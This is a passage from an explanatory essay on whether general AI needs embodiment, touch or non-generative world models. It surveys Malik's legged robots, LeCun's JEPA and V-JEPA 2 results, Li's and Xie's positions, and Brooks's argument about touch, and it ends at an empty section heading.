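Malik's third step comes from developmental psychology. He subscribes to the embodiment hypothesis, quoting the cognitive scientists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser: "intelligence emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment", as a result of sensorimotor activity. In a 2005 paper, they drew six lessons for AI from babies: be multimodal, be incremental, be physical, explore, be social and learn a language. Today's multimodal models follow the first and last fairly well.

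In the 2020 interview, Malik gave the example of a teenager learning to drive. He said driving lessons can be short because sixteen-year-olds are already "visual geniuses". They probably had most of that ability by the age of two, when they knew that the world is three-dimensional, that objects can hide one another and roughly how bodies move. The lessons only have to teach them how to control the car and what traffic is typically like. They can then cope with junk falling from a truck without having practised for it.

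This is an argument for pretraining. The teenager has a large stock of general knowledge and, like a fine-tuned model, adapts it to a new task with little data. Malik's point is about how the teenager acquired that knowledge. A child who turns an object over in her hands sees it from several sides and controls the movement herself, so she generates her own learning data.

Smith has attached sensors to babies to record what they see and hear. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarizes the Santa Fe Institute workshop in April 2022 where she described this work. In the first three months, babies mostly see faces. Crawlers of eight to ten months mostly see things on or near the floor, and toddlers who have begun to walk see much richer scenes. Smith also recorded young children playing with unfamiliar objects beside a parent, then tested which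 names they had learned. They learned a name more reliably if the object was close and in the centre of their view when the parent said it, and holding the object also helped.

When someone asked what would happen if an AI system simply trained on the babies' recordings, Smith answered that researchers had tried this and it improved learning. So a system that does no exploring of its own can still get part of the benefit of a child's exploration from recordings. But Smith added that learning from such data is different from being able to produce useful data for oneself in whatever situation comes next.

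### A robot that infers the ground from its own legs

Malik's alternative is easiest to understand from the robots his group has built. In July 2021, a month before the Stanford workshop, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a way for a four-legged robot to adjust to new ground in a fraction of a second. The robot was the A1, a fairly cheap model that weighs about 12 kg. Earlier methods needed several minutes of walking in each new setting to work out its properties, and a robot that cannot yet cope with a rocky slope would break itself in that time.

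Training took place entirely in simulation and had two stages. In the first, a network learned a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next movement, by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for wasted energy, jerky motion and hard footfalls. The simulator also gave the network 17 facts that a real robot has no direct way to know, including how slippery the ground was, how heavy the load was and how strong each motor was. A small network compressed these into eight numbers, written z. The policy is

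a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z(t))

where x is the robot's present state (joint angles and speeds, body tilt and which feet are touching the ground) and a is the set of joint angles it aims for next. This stage ran through 1.2 billion steps in about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. At the robot's rate of 100 decisions a second, that would be more than four months of continuous walking.

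On real ground, the robot can't read z directly. But the difference between how a leg is commanded to move and how it actually moves depends on the conditions, so it gives evidence about z. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The true z is available in the simulator, so the network could be trained to reduce the squared error of its estimate.

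In this stage, Kumar and colleagues collected the training data by letting the robot walk on the network's own poor early estimates of z, so that it stumbled and the network learned from the stumbles. If the robot had walked with the true z, the network would have been trained only on smooth walking and would have failed after the first slip. A recording of someone else's competent behaviour has the same gap, because it contains few of the mistakes that the learner itself will make.

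With no further training, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of its attempts on the steps of a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs. In simulated tests the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 52.1% without the second network and 76.2% for a version given the true z. Many of the real-world figures come from only five trials per condition, so the simulated comparison is better evidence that adaptation improves performance. Sudden drops and tangles of rocks could still make the blind robot fall. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on two-legged robots, had to tune the walking policy further because the policy had been trained with perfect estimates of z, and the real estimates were imperfect.

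Rapid Motor Adaptation uses no recorded human data. Every training example results from the network's own commands, although people wrote the simulator's physics and the rewards. Once the robot is out of the simulator, its weights stay fixed and only the eight-number estimate changes, in response to the last half-second. A deployed language model similarly responds to the text in its prompt without changing its weights. A robot can therefore adapt quickly with fixed weights, at least to conditions that resemble some of those in training.

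### Legs that teach the eyes

In *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision*, Loquercio, Kumar and Malik (2022) trained a robot dog that did keep learning after deployment. They wanted it to see stairs ahead with a single colour camera. Rendering realistic images is too slow for a simulator that has to run so many steps, so they trained the walking in simulation and the vision in the real world.

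The simulator gave the policy the height of the ground just ahead of the robot. The real robot had to estimate this height from camera images, and training a vision network to do that would normally require people to label thousands of images with the right heights. Loquercio and colleagues got the labels from the robot's legs instead. When the robot's feet reach a step, its joint angles can be used to work out the step's height, and the camera saw that same step a moment earlier (1.5 seconds, according to Malik's Berkeley lecture). The vision network therefore learned to predict, from the current image, the height that would later be calculated from the joint angles. The robot has to walk to collect this data, but it can already walk clumsily without vision, tapping each step before climbing it.

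After 26 minutes of real walking, the seeing robot did not fail in five trials on each of four staircases, where the blind robot succeeded about half the time. The seeing robot's average speed was 26% higher. It then climbed 80% of staircases it had never seen, but only 60% of steep slopes. When the researchers rotated the camera, the robot walked worse, but it recovered after 80 seconds of new experience.

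This method resembles next-token prediction in that both learn by predicting what comes next, and neither needs anyone to label the data. But the robot predicts a quantity that it needs and that its body will measure, and its own walking determines which images it sees. The experiment included a small test of whether that second difference matters. With about the same amount of data, a vision network did better when each improved version of the robot collected the next batch than when the blind robot collected all the data. Part of the advantage came from cleaner data, because the blind robot's stumbles spoiled some of its measurements, so the test only modestly supports the idea that a learner benefits from choosing its own experience.

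Loquercio and colleagues wrote that Gibson's slogan is false if taken literally, because blind people can walk. But their results supported its spirit, since looking ahead made walking faster and more reliable.

Neither robot can follow an instruction or recognize a cup. They are good evidence that a machine can learn to walk without recorded human knowledge, but little evidence on whether the same kind of learning can grow into general intelligence. Malik's group has since moved to harder problems. His 2024 abstract mentions humanoid walking, finding a television or a potted plant in an unfamiliar rented flat, and twisting the caps off bottles, for which he considers touch essential alongside vision. He also writes that robots imitating people on video "would go a long way" towards solving the data problem. His team is working towards this by reconstructing the three-dimensional movements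 of bodies, hands and objects from video. So Malik, too, expects recorded human behaviour to be part of the answer, provided that a robot can extract the movements it needs from it.

### The argument in 2026

In June 2026 Malik was advising vision researchers that "the real action is at the sensorimotor level". Vincent Sitzmann of MIT sees a different future for the field. He has written that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away", as Woods (2026) reports in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. Sitzmann expects world models to skip intermediate steps such as three-dimensional reconstruction and solve a more general problem directly. Malik's plan for learning from video, by contrast, depends on reconstruction.

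*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed recent version of the biological case, drawing on neuroscience. It argues that current AI is built in the wrong order. People attach language to a model of the world they already have, while robot builders usually start with a language model and attach vision and action to it. The paper's example is the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A person learns the word "fragile" after years of handling things and sometimes breaking them, whereas a robot built on a language model starts with the word and must then connect it to how it moves its hand.

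Proponents' best evidence that abstract thought depends on movement comes from research on navigation. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the animal is in a particular place, and others, called grid cells, fire at regularly spaced points, like a coordinate system. When rats learn to hold down a lever until a rising tone reaches the right pitch, some of these cells fire at particular pitches. In people who have learned how competent and popular a set of fictional characters are, brain scans show a pattern compatible with a grid as they reason about those characters. If the brain reuses its navigation system for abstract thought, then abstract thought's dependence on movement may be more than historical. The human evidence is correlational, though, so it doesn't show that the reasoning would fail without the grid.

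Some of the same biology fits the embodiment hypothesis less well. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid-like activity can appear before an animal has explored anything, and that experience then calibrates a system largely set up in advance. This is a strength of animal brains, as they say, but it means that much of the useful structure comes from evolution rather than from the individual's own sensing and moving. Karpathy made a similar point in his reply to Sutton when he argued that something has to supply the starting point. The biology leaves open whether human text could supply a different starting point.

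### Does adding images and video answer the objection?

Malik called text models "castles in the air", and Bommasani and Liang proposed images and video as the remedy. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that the remedy does not work.

Spiegel starts from the Othello experiment, in which a network trained on lists of moves came to represent the board. He points out that Othello is a game of symbols, which you can play with pen and paper, but you can't sweep a floor that way. A model may therefore predict text about floors well by learning rules about words, without understanding floors. He thinks adding other media would not fix this, because developers typically train a separate module for each and then join them in a shared vector space. One picture can have many correct captions and one instruction many correct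 movements, so forcing each pair together loses much of what connects them. He would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. He also objects that models absorb the concepts people already have without gaining the ability to form new ones.

His essay also disputes the usual reading of Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". He notes that convolutional networks and the attention mechanism in transformers both came from people thinking about the structure of a problem, so the lesson cannot be that all assumptions are mistakes. He adds that splitting the world into "text" and "images" is itself an assumption built in by hand.

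Since 2025, the objection to separate modules has weakened considerably, because models such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 no longer use them, and removing them was a large part of what Spiegel asked for. The objection about new concepts also looks weaker after the new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The objection about sweeping the floor still stands, because a network that learns from videos of sweeping never chooses a stroke or gets feedback on a bad one.

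Reinforcement learning supplies such feedback for tasks like writing code, so Malik's original objection to passive training on text no longer describes frontier models. A narrower objection still holds, because these models get very little of this feedback from the physical world. Whether that matters for general intelligence depends partly on how far practice in code and games carries over to handling physical objects, and on whether a simulator can provide the rest, as it did for Malik's own robots.

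### Does the order of evolution bind engineers?

Malik says that AI does not have to "slavishly mimic" the development of a baby. Evolution had to begin with movement because there was no language to learn from, while developers start with a huge stock of text by people who wrote about what they did with their bodies. The biological order might reflect only what was available at the time.

Evidence from around 2021 seemed to favour Malik. Marcus and Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. At the Santa Fe workshop, Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones described testing three language models on sentences such as one in which Tom, tired of blowing on the coals, grabs either a newspaper or a rock to fan the flames. All three struggled to tell the sensible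 object from the absurd one, but GPT-3, by far the largest, did best, as believers in scaling would have expected.

Malik also wrote in 2021 that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings, a judgement that has not held up. Models that began with language now write software and prove conjectures that specialists had failed to prove, so for a wide range of intellectual work, AI can start with language rather than with perception and action. His claim that a broad AI needs perception and action is better supported if "broad" includes ordinary physical work, where Moravec's gap remains.

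Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the biological features they describe are essential to intelligence or incidental to how animals evolved. They think active and passive learning could converge on similar representations in some domains, such as space, and they acknowledge that neurobiology doesn't yet give engineers a precise enough method to follow. They also suggest that language came first in AI partly because text is compact, plentiful and easy to process on existing chips, while sensorimotor experience is continuous and takes more resources to handle. If so, the success of starting with language isn't evidence that it is the best order, because hardly anyone has tried starting with sensorimotor experience at a comparable scale.

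The disagreement would narrow if someone measured how much physical experience a language-first system needs before the word "fragile" changes how it grips an object. If a modest amount of robot data is enough, it matters little whether language or physical experience comes first. But if the system needs nearly as much data for each new object or robot hand as it would if trained from scratch, then Malik is right that language did not provide a foundation.

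### Percy Liang's reply

Liang used Malik's phrase in the title of his talk at the Santa Fe workshop, "Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?" He accepted that people differ from foundation models in ways that might matter. People learn through several senses, generate new data by acting, see the consequences of their actions, and have more modular brains. He proposed research into what a model loses without each of these. Because the models had surprised everyone so often, he thought people should be humble about predicting what the models would never do.

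He offered two pieces of evidence that passive data contain more information than people assume. The first was that blind children learn to use colour words surprisingly well, because the way people talk about colours carries a lot of information about them. Liang compared this to an algorithm that sorts things into the right groups without knowing what the groups are called. The second came from models trained on sequences of images showing the steps of a process, such as making a peanut butter sandwich. Labelling the actions between the images helped the models predict the sequence, but it mainly shortened training and did less for their eventual performance.

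The example of colour supports a smaller claim than Liang needs. A blind child can touch, hear and move, so language fills in one missing sense for a learner who already has a working model of everything else, which a text-only model lacks. The sandwich result bears more directly on Malik's view, since it suggests that a model can work out the actions from the pictures if it sees enough of them. But the models only had to predict the next picture, not spread the peanut butter, and a model that predicts the knife's path well enough for the picture could still be wrong about how hard to press.

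In the discussion, one participant objected that what works in principle may be impractical, and that a better understanding of intelligence might lead to much smaller systems. Liang replied that there might still be large gains before scaling reached its practical limits. He said bigger models and more varied data had already overcome many limitations, and asked whether there was any reason in principle why this should stop.

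The participants also disagreed about what would count as scaling up. Some thought that adding images to a text model was a change in kind. Liang was not committed to transformers or to any particular relationship between a model and the outside world, and he accepted that a foundation model might be part of a robot's control system. His position is therefore closer to (c), that some learned system at large scale will be enough, than to (b), and Malik can accept (c). Millhouse and colleagues observe that if general intelligence needs changes that large, the people who insisted on embodiment could fairly claim to have been right.

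## The case for a different way of predicting the world

Yann LeCun agrees with Malik that most human knowledge doesn't come from language. But his objection is about what a system learns to predict, and it would apply even to a machine without a body. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a video generator learns to predict frames. LeCun thinks a machine will understand the physical world only if it learns to predict something more abstract than tokens or frames.

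LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent twelve years at Meta. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded AMI Labs in Paris to pursue this idea. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to IBM. In its statement of purpose, AMI Labs says that generative models have been astonishingly successful with language but "do not work well" on data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable.

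### Why a video frame is not like a word

Nobody can be sure which word comes after "she poured the tea into the", but a language model can assign a probability to each token in a fixed list.

LeCun argues that no such list exists for video. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he imagines a camera panning across a room. A system might predict that a wall and a light will come into view, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. The number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits. LeCun said that nobody knows how to usefully represent a probability distribution over so many possibilities.

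One approach is to train a network to output a single frame and penalize it for the squared error in each pixel. Suppose a ball rolls behind a box and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. The output with the lowest expected error is the average of the two futures, a frame with a half-transparent ball on each side, which never happens. LeCun calls such outputs blurry averages.

He said that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting pixels, and that it had been "a complete failure". He also pointed to masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing patches of an image. The same network learned much better features when researchers trained it on labelled images.

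In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun compares his alternative to the way scientists work. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature. It works because it leaves out the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure. LeCun thinks intelligence is rooted in finding such descriptions and making predictions within them.

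### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often supports his case by comparing a child with a language model, and his figures have changed over the years. In the 2024 interview, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second, which gives 10^15 bytes. The largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to finish. The child had therefore received about fifty times as much data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains the 20 megabytes per second as two million nerve fibres carrying ten bytes per second each.

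LeCun has since lowered his estimate for the child and raised his estimate for the model. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version in which the child takes in about one megabyte per second and both totals come to roughly 10^14 bytes. Over 16,000 hours, one megabyte per second gives only 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, while two would give 1.15 × 10^14. The Decoder's report on his debate with Adam Brown combines the old rate of 20 megabytes per second with the new total of 10^14 bytes, about a tenth of what that rate implies. In July 2026 he again described the two amounts as about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

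The lower rate is closer to what physiologists have found. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that each human retina sends the brain about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, per second.

With the revised figures, the comparison shows that a child takes in as many bytes in four years as a person could read in 400,000, but it no longer shows that text is too small a dataset. The difference in time is still striking. However, a byte of vision and a byte of text don't carry the same amount of information, since most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as a moment before. Lex Fridman argued to LeCun that text, by contrast, is already compressed, because people choose what is worth writing down.

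LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage, because self-supervised learning would have nothing to learn if the parts of the data were unrelated. Redundancy is a good reason to train on video, but it also means that counting bytes overstates how much a model can learn from it.

The comparison also leaves out what a child inherits, which Karpathy stressed in his reply to Sutton. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, a negligible amount next to 10^14 bytes, so counting bytes misses nearly everything that evolution contributes. A child born blind gets no data through the optic nerve but still learns how objects fall, break and fit together.

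A shortage of video can't be machines' main problem. LeCun's team has trained a model on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. Nvidia trained its video generator Cosmos on 20 million hours, over a thousand times what the child has seen. Neither model can clear a dinner table, LeCun's favourite example of a task a ten-year-old can do at the first attempt. If a child learns more from far less, the explanation must be what the child inherits, what it does, or how it learns, and LeCun's case depends on the last of these.

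### How a joint-embedding architecture learns

LeCun proposed his alternative in 2022 and called it a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of input, like the vectors for image patches in Gemma 4. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version for video that they built at Meta with LeCun. It learns in four steps:

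1. The training program cuts a video clip y into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and removes some of them. The visible remainder is x.
2. A network called the encoder, E, turns x into embeddings.
3. A smaller network called the predictor, P, takes these embeddings and a set of markers, Δ, that show where the missing blocks were. It outputs a guess at the embeddings of the missing blocks.
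4. A second copy of the encoder, E′, processes the whole clip. The program compares its embeddings for the missing blocks with the predictor's guesses.

The loss is the total absolute difference between the two:

loss = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(E′(y)) ‖₁

The system predicts embeddings of the missing part of the video, not its pixels. The encoder determines what information the embeddings contain, and unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, only raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the encoder to discard such detail and keep what can be predicted, such as the path of a ball.

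The same pressure could push the encoder to drop everything. If it gave every video the same embedding, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun describes preventing it as the main difficulty of the method. V-JEPA 2 uses two devices to prevent it. The first is a stop-gradient, written sg, which means that training moves the guess toward the target but never the other way round. The second is the copy E′, which isn't trained directly. Its weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights, so the target changes slowly. These devices work in practice, but a collapsed encoder would still have a loss of zero.

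LeCun thinks of the prediction error as an energy that should be low for things that happen and high for things that don't. A collapsed system gives everything zero energy, so it doesn't distinguish a falling glass from a floating one.

### V-JEPA 2 and its robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on a million images and a million hours of video, and it improved with scale. Its average accuracy on six tests of recognizing actions and objects rose 1.0 point when the training set grew from 2 million to 22 million videos, 1.5 points when the model grew from 300 million to a billion parameters, and 0.8 points with longer training. Higher resolution and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points and the average to 88.2%.

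The V-JEPA 2 results give some support to LeCun's complaint about pixels. The billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on a test of recognizing what hands do to objects. VideoMAEv2, a model of the same size that learned by reconstructing missing pixels, scored 56.1%. The second figure comes from earlier work that may have used a different testing method, so the gap is only approximate. Encoders that learned from pictures paired with text did better than V-JEPA 2 at naming objects in photographs, but far worse on the hand test.

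To control a robot, a model also has to predict the effects of actions. To build V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a teleoperated robot arm. For each frame, the predictor received the position of the gripper and the next movement as seven numbers, and learned to predict the embedding of the next frame.

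The robot plans its movements from a picture of the goal, which a person supplies and the encoder turns into an embedding. The planner samples 800 possible movements, and the predictor estimates the embedding each would lead to. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's, samples 800 more around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then carries out the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

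Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that had trained on over a million robot recordings and that they trained further on the full dataset from which their 62 hours came. The average success rates were:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
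| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, after training Cosmos to predict the results of the robot arm's movements. In the one laboratory where they ran this test, Cosmos never managed to pick up and place an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. On the task of grasping the box, both models succeeded in 20% of trials. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many candidate movements, which means V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated each candidate about 150 times faster. That speed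 is the strongest practical argument for predicting embeddings. But the comparison doesn't show that Cosmos predicted worse, because it had fewer candidates to choose from.

The robot also had more help than the table shows. A person gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal when it had to pick up and place an object. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The model's predictions also became less accurate the further ahead they went.

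LeCun acknowledges the larger problem behind those intermediate pictures. In a January talk at Davos, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he gave the example of planning a trip from New York to Paris. A person first decides to catch a plane, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to walk to the lift, and doesn't plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. He thinks a machine needs several stacked world models, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail, and he called the problem "completely unsolved". The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) include a hierarchical JEPA among the building blocks of his proposal, but V-JEPA 2-AC has only one level.

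### What has followed in 2026

AMI Labs has not yet announced a successor to V-JEPA 2. Michael Rabbat, who helped lead that project and is now AMI's vice president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

The most influential new design has been much smaller. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that trains its encoder and predictor together, straight from pixels. It competes with world models built on large pretrained encoders and plans up to 48 times faster. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses it for a robot, gives the loss as

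loss = ‖ P(E(o), a) − E(o′) ‖² + λR(E)

where o is what the robot observes now, a is its action and o′ is what it observes next. R is a penalty that grows as the embeddings depart from a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets its weight. A collapsed encoder now pays a large penalty, so this design no longer needs a slowly changing copy.

Two papers this autumn found that preventing collapse is not enough. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that the usual remedies constrain only overall statistics, so an encoder can satisfy them and still lose the information about what causes what. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), the planner chooses actions by their distance from the goal, but training does nothing to make those distances meaningful. With three common remedies, including the one in LeWorldModel, the encoder placed tipped cups among upright ones. A robot that relies on such distances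 may knock a cup over and register the task as complete.

These findings show a weakness in LeCun's analogy with the gas law. Physicists chose to ignore the molecules because they wanted to predict pressure. A JEPA that learns from passive video is not trained for a particular task, and it tends to drop whatever is hard to predict, which a later task may require. For example, it is hard to predict from video whether a jar's lid is stuck, but this matters a great deal when a robot has to open the jar.

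The rolling ball is a problem here too. Anyone trying to catch it needs to know which side it will come out on, so a good encoder should keep that information. But V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single answer, and training pushes that answer toward a compromise between left and right. The averaging that LeCun criticizes in pixel prediction can therefore also happen in embeddings. His proposal addresses this in theory with an extra input that represents whatever the system can't yet see, so that changing the input produces a different predicted future. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, but researchers have verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

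### Where Fei-Fei Li and Saining Xie differ

Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, also thinks language alone is not enough. She calls what is missing "spatial intelligence" and founded World Labs to build it. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she wrote that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force.

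Li's method, however, is the one LeCun rejects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that the company pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. It generates pictures one after another by diffusion, and can produce a minute of video or reconstruct a room from a few photographs. The company describes it as "built to scale" and expects its performance to keep rising with computing power. Li wants a model that can render a garden from an angle no camera has captured, so she needs much of the detail that LeCun wants to discard. LeCun also defines a world model differently, as one that enables an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions.

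Li does not think scaling a generator will be enough for robots. In July, World Labs bought SceniX, a simulation company. In *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), she and one of its founders discuss how to turn real places into simulations where robots can practise, and why training robots may need a fundamentally different approach from training language models.

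Saining Xie has closer institutional ties to LeCun, as chief science officer of AMI Labs (Serena's *AMI Labs* lists him among the founders). He criticizes the research community as much as the method. Datawhale's *Frontier Debates* quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley "has been hypnotized by LLMs", and describes a dispute over whether language is a tool for AI research or its "opium". The same lecture discusses whether language models follow Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" or violate it, a doubt Sutton himself has raised.

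Xie's own work suggests that generation and understanding need not compete. In 2022, he and William Peebles designed the diffusion transformer, which became a standard basis for image and video generators. Two years later, he and other colleagues trained image generators to match their internal activity to that of an encoder trained without reconstructing pixels. The generators learned more than 17 times faster. So a generator benefits from the kind of representation LeCun wants, and a company that needed both a generator and such a representation could train them together.

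### The replies

LeCun's argument about finite vocabularies is weaker than he suggests. There are also too many possible 100-token passages to list (the number has about 540 digits), but language models can handle them by predicting one token at a time. Digital images are finite too, and in 2016 DeepMind researchers predicted them one pixel at a time, assigning a probability to each of the 256 possible values. So a model can represent a probability distribution over images. The better objection to predicting pixels is that the model uses most of its resources on detail that nobody needs.

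Diffusion models avoid the blurry average in another way. The network learns to recover pictures that have had noise added. If the noise is slight, the picture still shows which side of the box the ball is on, so the best estimate is sharp. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Early on, the estimate is a mixture of left and right, but each small step makes one side more likely, and the final picture shows one ball. Over many runs, each starting from different noise, the ball comes out on each side about half the time. The network has therefore learned the distribution without representing it explicitly.

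LeCun knows this and described the process to Manyika in much the same way. At Davos, he complained that diffusion produces attractive video that fails to capture the underlying dynamics. This objection concerns what the models learn, which experiments on physics can test, and no longer whether they can represent uncertainty. Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich, told him there that predicting pixels can work for narrow tasks in which a robot starts from a known position. LeCun answered "absolutely no way in hell", but several groups now control robots with models that learned to predict video.

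Generative models also have the advantage that they can't collapse, because a model that gave every picture the same embedding couldn't reproduce the differences between them. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a world model should simulate every possibility an agent could act on, and proposes a generative model that combines several levels of abstraction. The paper thus accepts LeCun's hierarchy but not his objection to generation.

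Others doubt his claim in the 2024 interview that a system most probably can't build a good world model by predicting text. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, replies that text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. A model that learns to continue "he let go of the glass and" practices predicting the result of an action, though only in as much detail as writers give.

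LeCun also said in 2024 that language models could not really reason and "certainly can't plan". The mathematical proofs of 2026 count heavily against his claim about reasoning, and agents that finish day-long software projects count against his claim about planning. He now grants that some systems reason by generating many candidates and picking the best, but says they are no longer pure language models. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner also samples candidates and keeps the best, but it ranks them by their predicted physical results. A language model has no comparable way to check a grip before trying it.

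Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sceptical of world models as a category. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview, 蒋 (2026) reports her view that the term has become a label for everything current AI lacks. She says it is unclear what such a model should represent, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

V-JEPA 2 improved with more data and parameters, so LeCun's own results give no reason to doubt (c), that some learned system at large scale will be enough. V-JEPA 2 also fits (b) fairly well, which requires recorded human media to remain the main source of knowledge about the world. The model learned from a million hours of video that people had filmed, mostly for YouTube, and 62 hours of robot data. LeCun says most learning should happen before a system has any particular body, and here he differs from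 Malik, whose robots learn from the results of their own movements. LeCun rejects (b) because he thinks the builders of current multimodal models chose the wrong thing to predict. If a frontier laboratory added a JEPA loss to its next multimodal model and the model became much better with physical objects, he would be right about the objective, but supporters of scaling would still be right about most of what they expected.

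## The roboticists' case from touch and scarce data

LeCun disagrees with the makers of video generators about what a model should learn to predict. Rodney Brooks thinks video is the wrong material for teaching robots to use their hands, whatever the model is trained to predict, and Ken Goldberg thinks robots have far too little data of any suitable kind. People often conflate Brooks's and Goldberg's objections, but they have different implications. If Brooks is right, another million hours of video won't teach a robot to light a match, whereas if Goldberg is right, the present approach will probably work eventually and the question is how long it will take.

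### What hands lose without touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks criticized Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoid robots on video of people doing chores. He has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers with them when humanoids are coming.

Like Sutton, the companies argue from precedent. Networks that learn every step from input to output have already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling. Brooks replies that people had prepared the input in each case. Speech systems received sound that engineers had already cut into short frames and sorted by frequency, using methods that grew out of compressing phone calls. Image networks had a built-in structure, modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, that recognizes a pattern wherever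 it appears. Language models start from tokens, which depend on the invention of writing. This preparation was possible because people had long ago learned to record sound, pictures and words for other people. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much hands depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetized, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles as she turns it round, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings respond to the faint vibration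 of an object that is starting to slip, which a camera would have trouble seeing.

The videos are good evidence that touch matters to someone who has always relied on it. They are weaker evidence that a machine needs it, because a machine that has never had touch could learn from the start to get by with sight, and the woman did eventually light her match. Brooks's argument about prepared inputs is also weaker now, because large networks such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 do without much of the preparation he describes. His point about recording holds up better, because those networks still needed huge archives of sound and pictures, and no such archive of touch exists.

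Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Current systems learn a policy that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### Robots with and without touch

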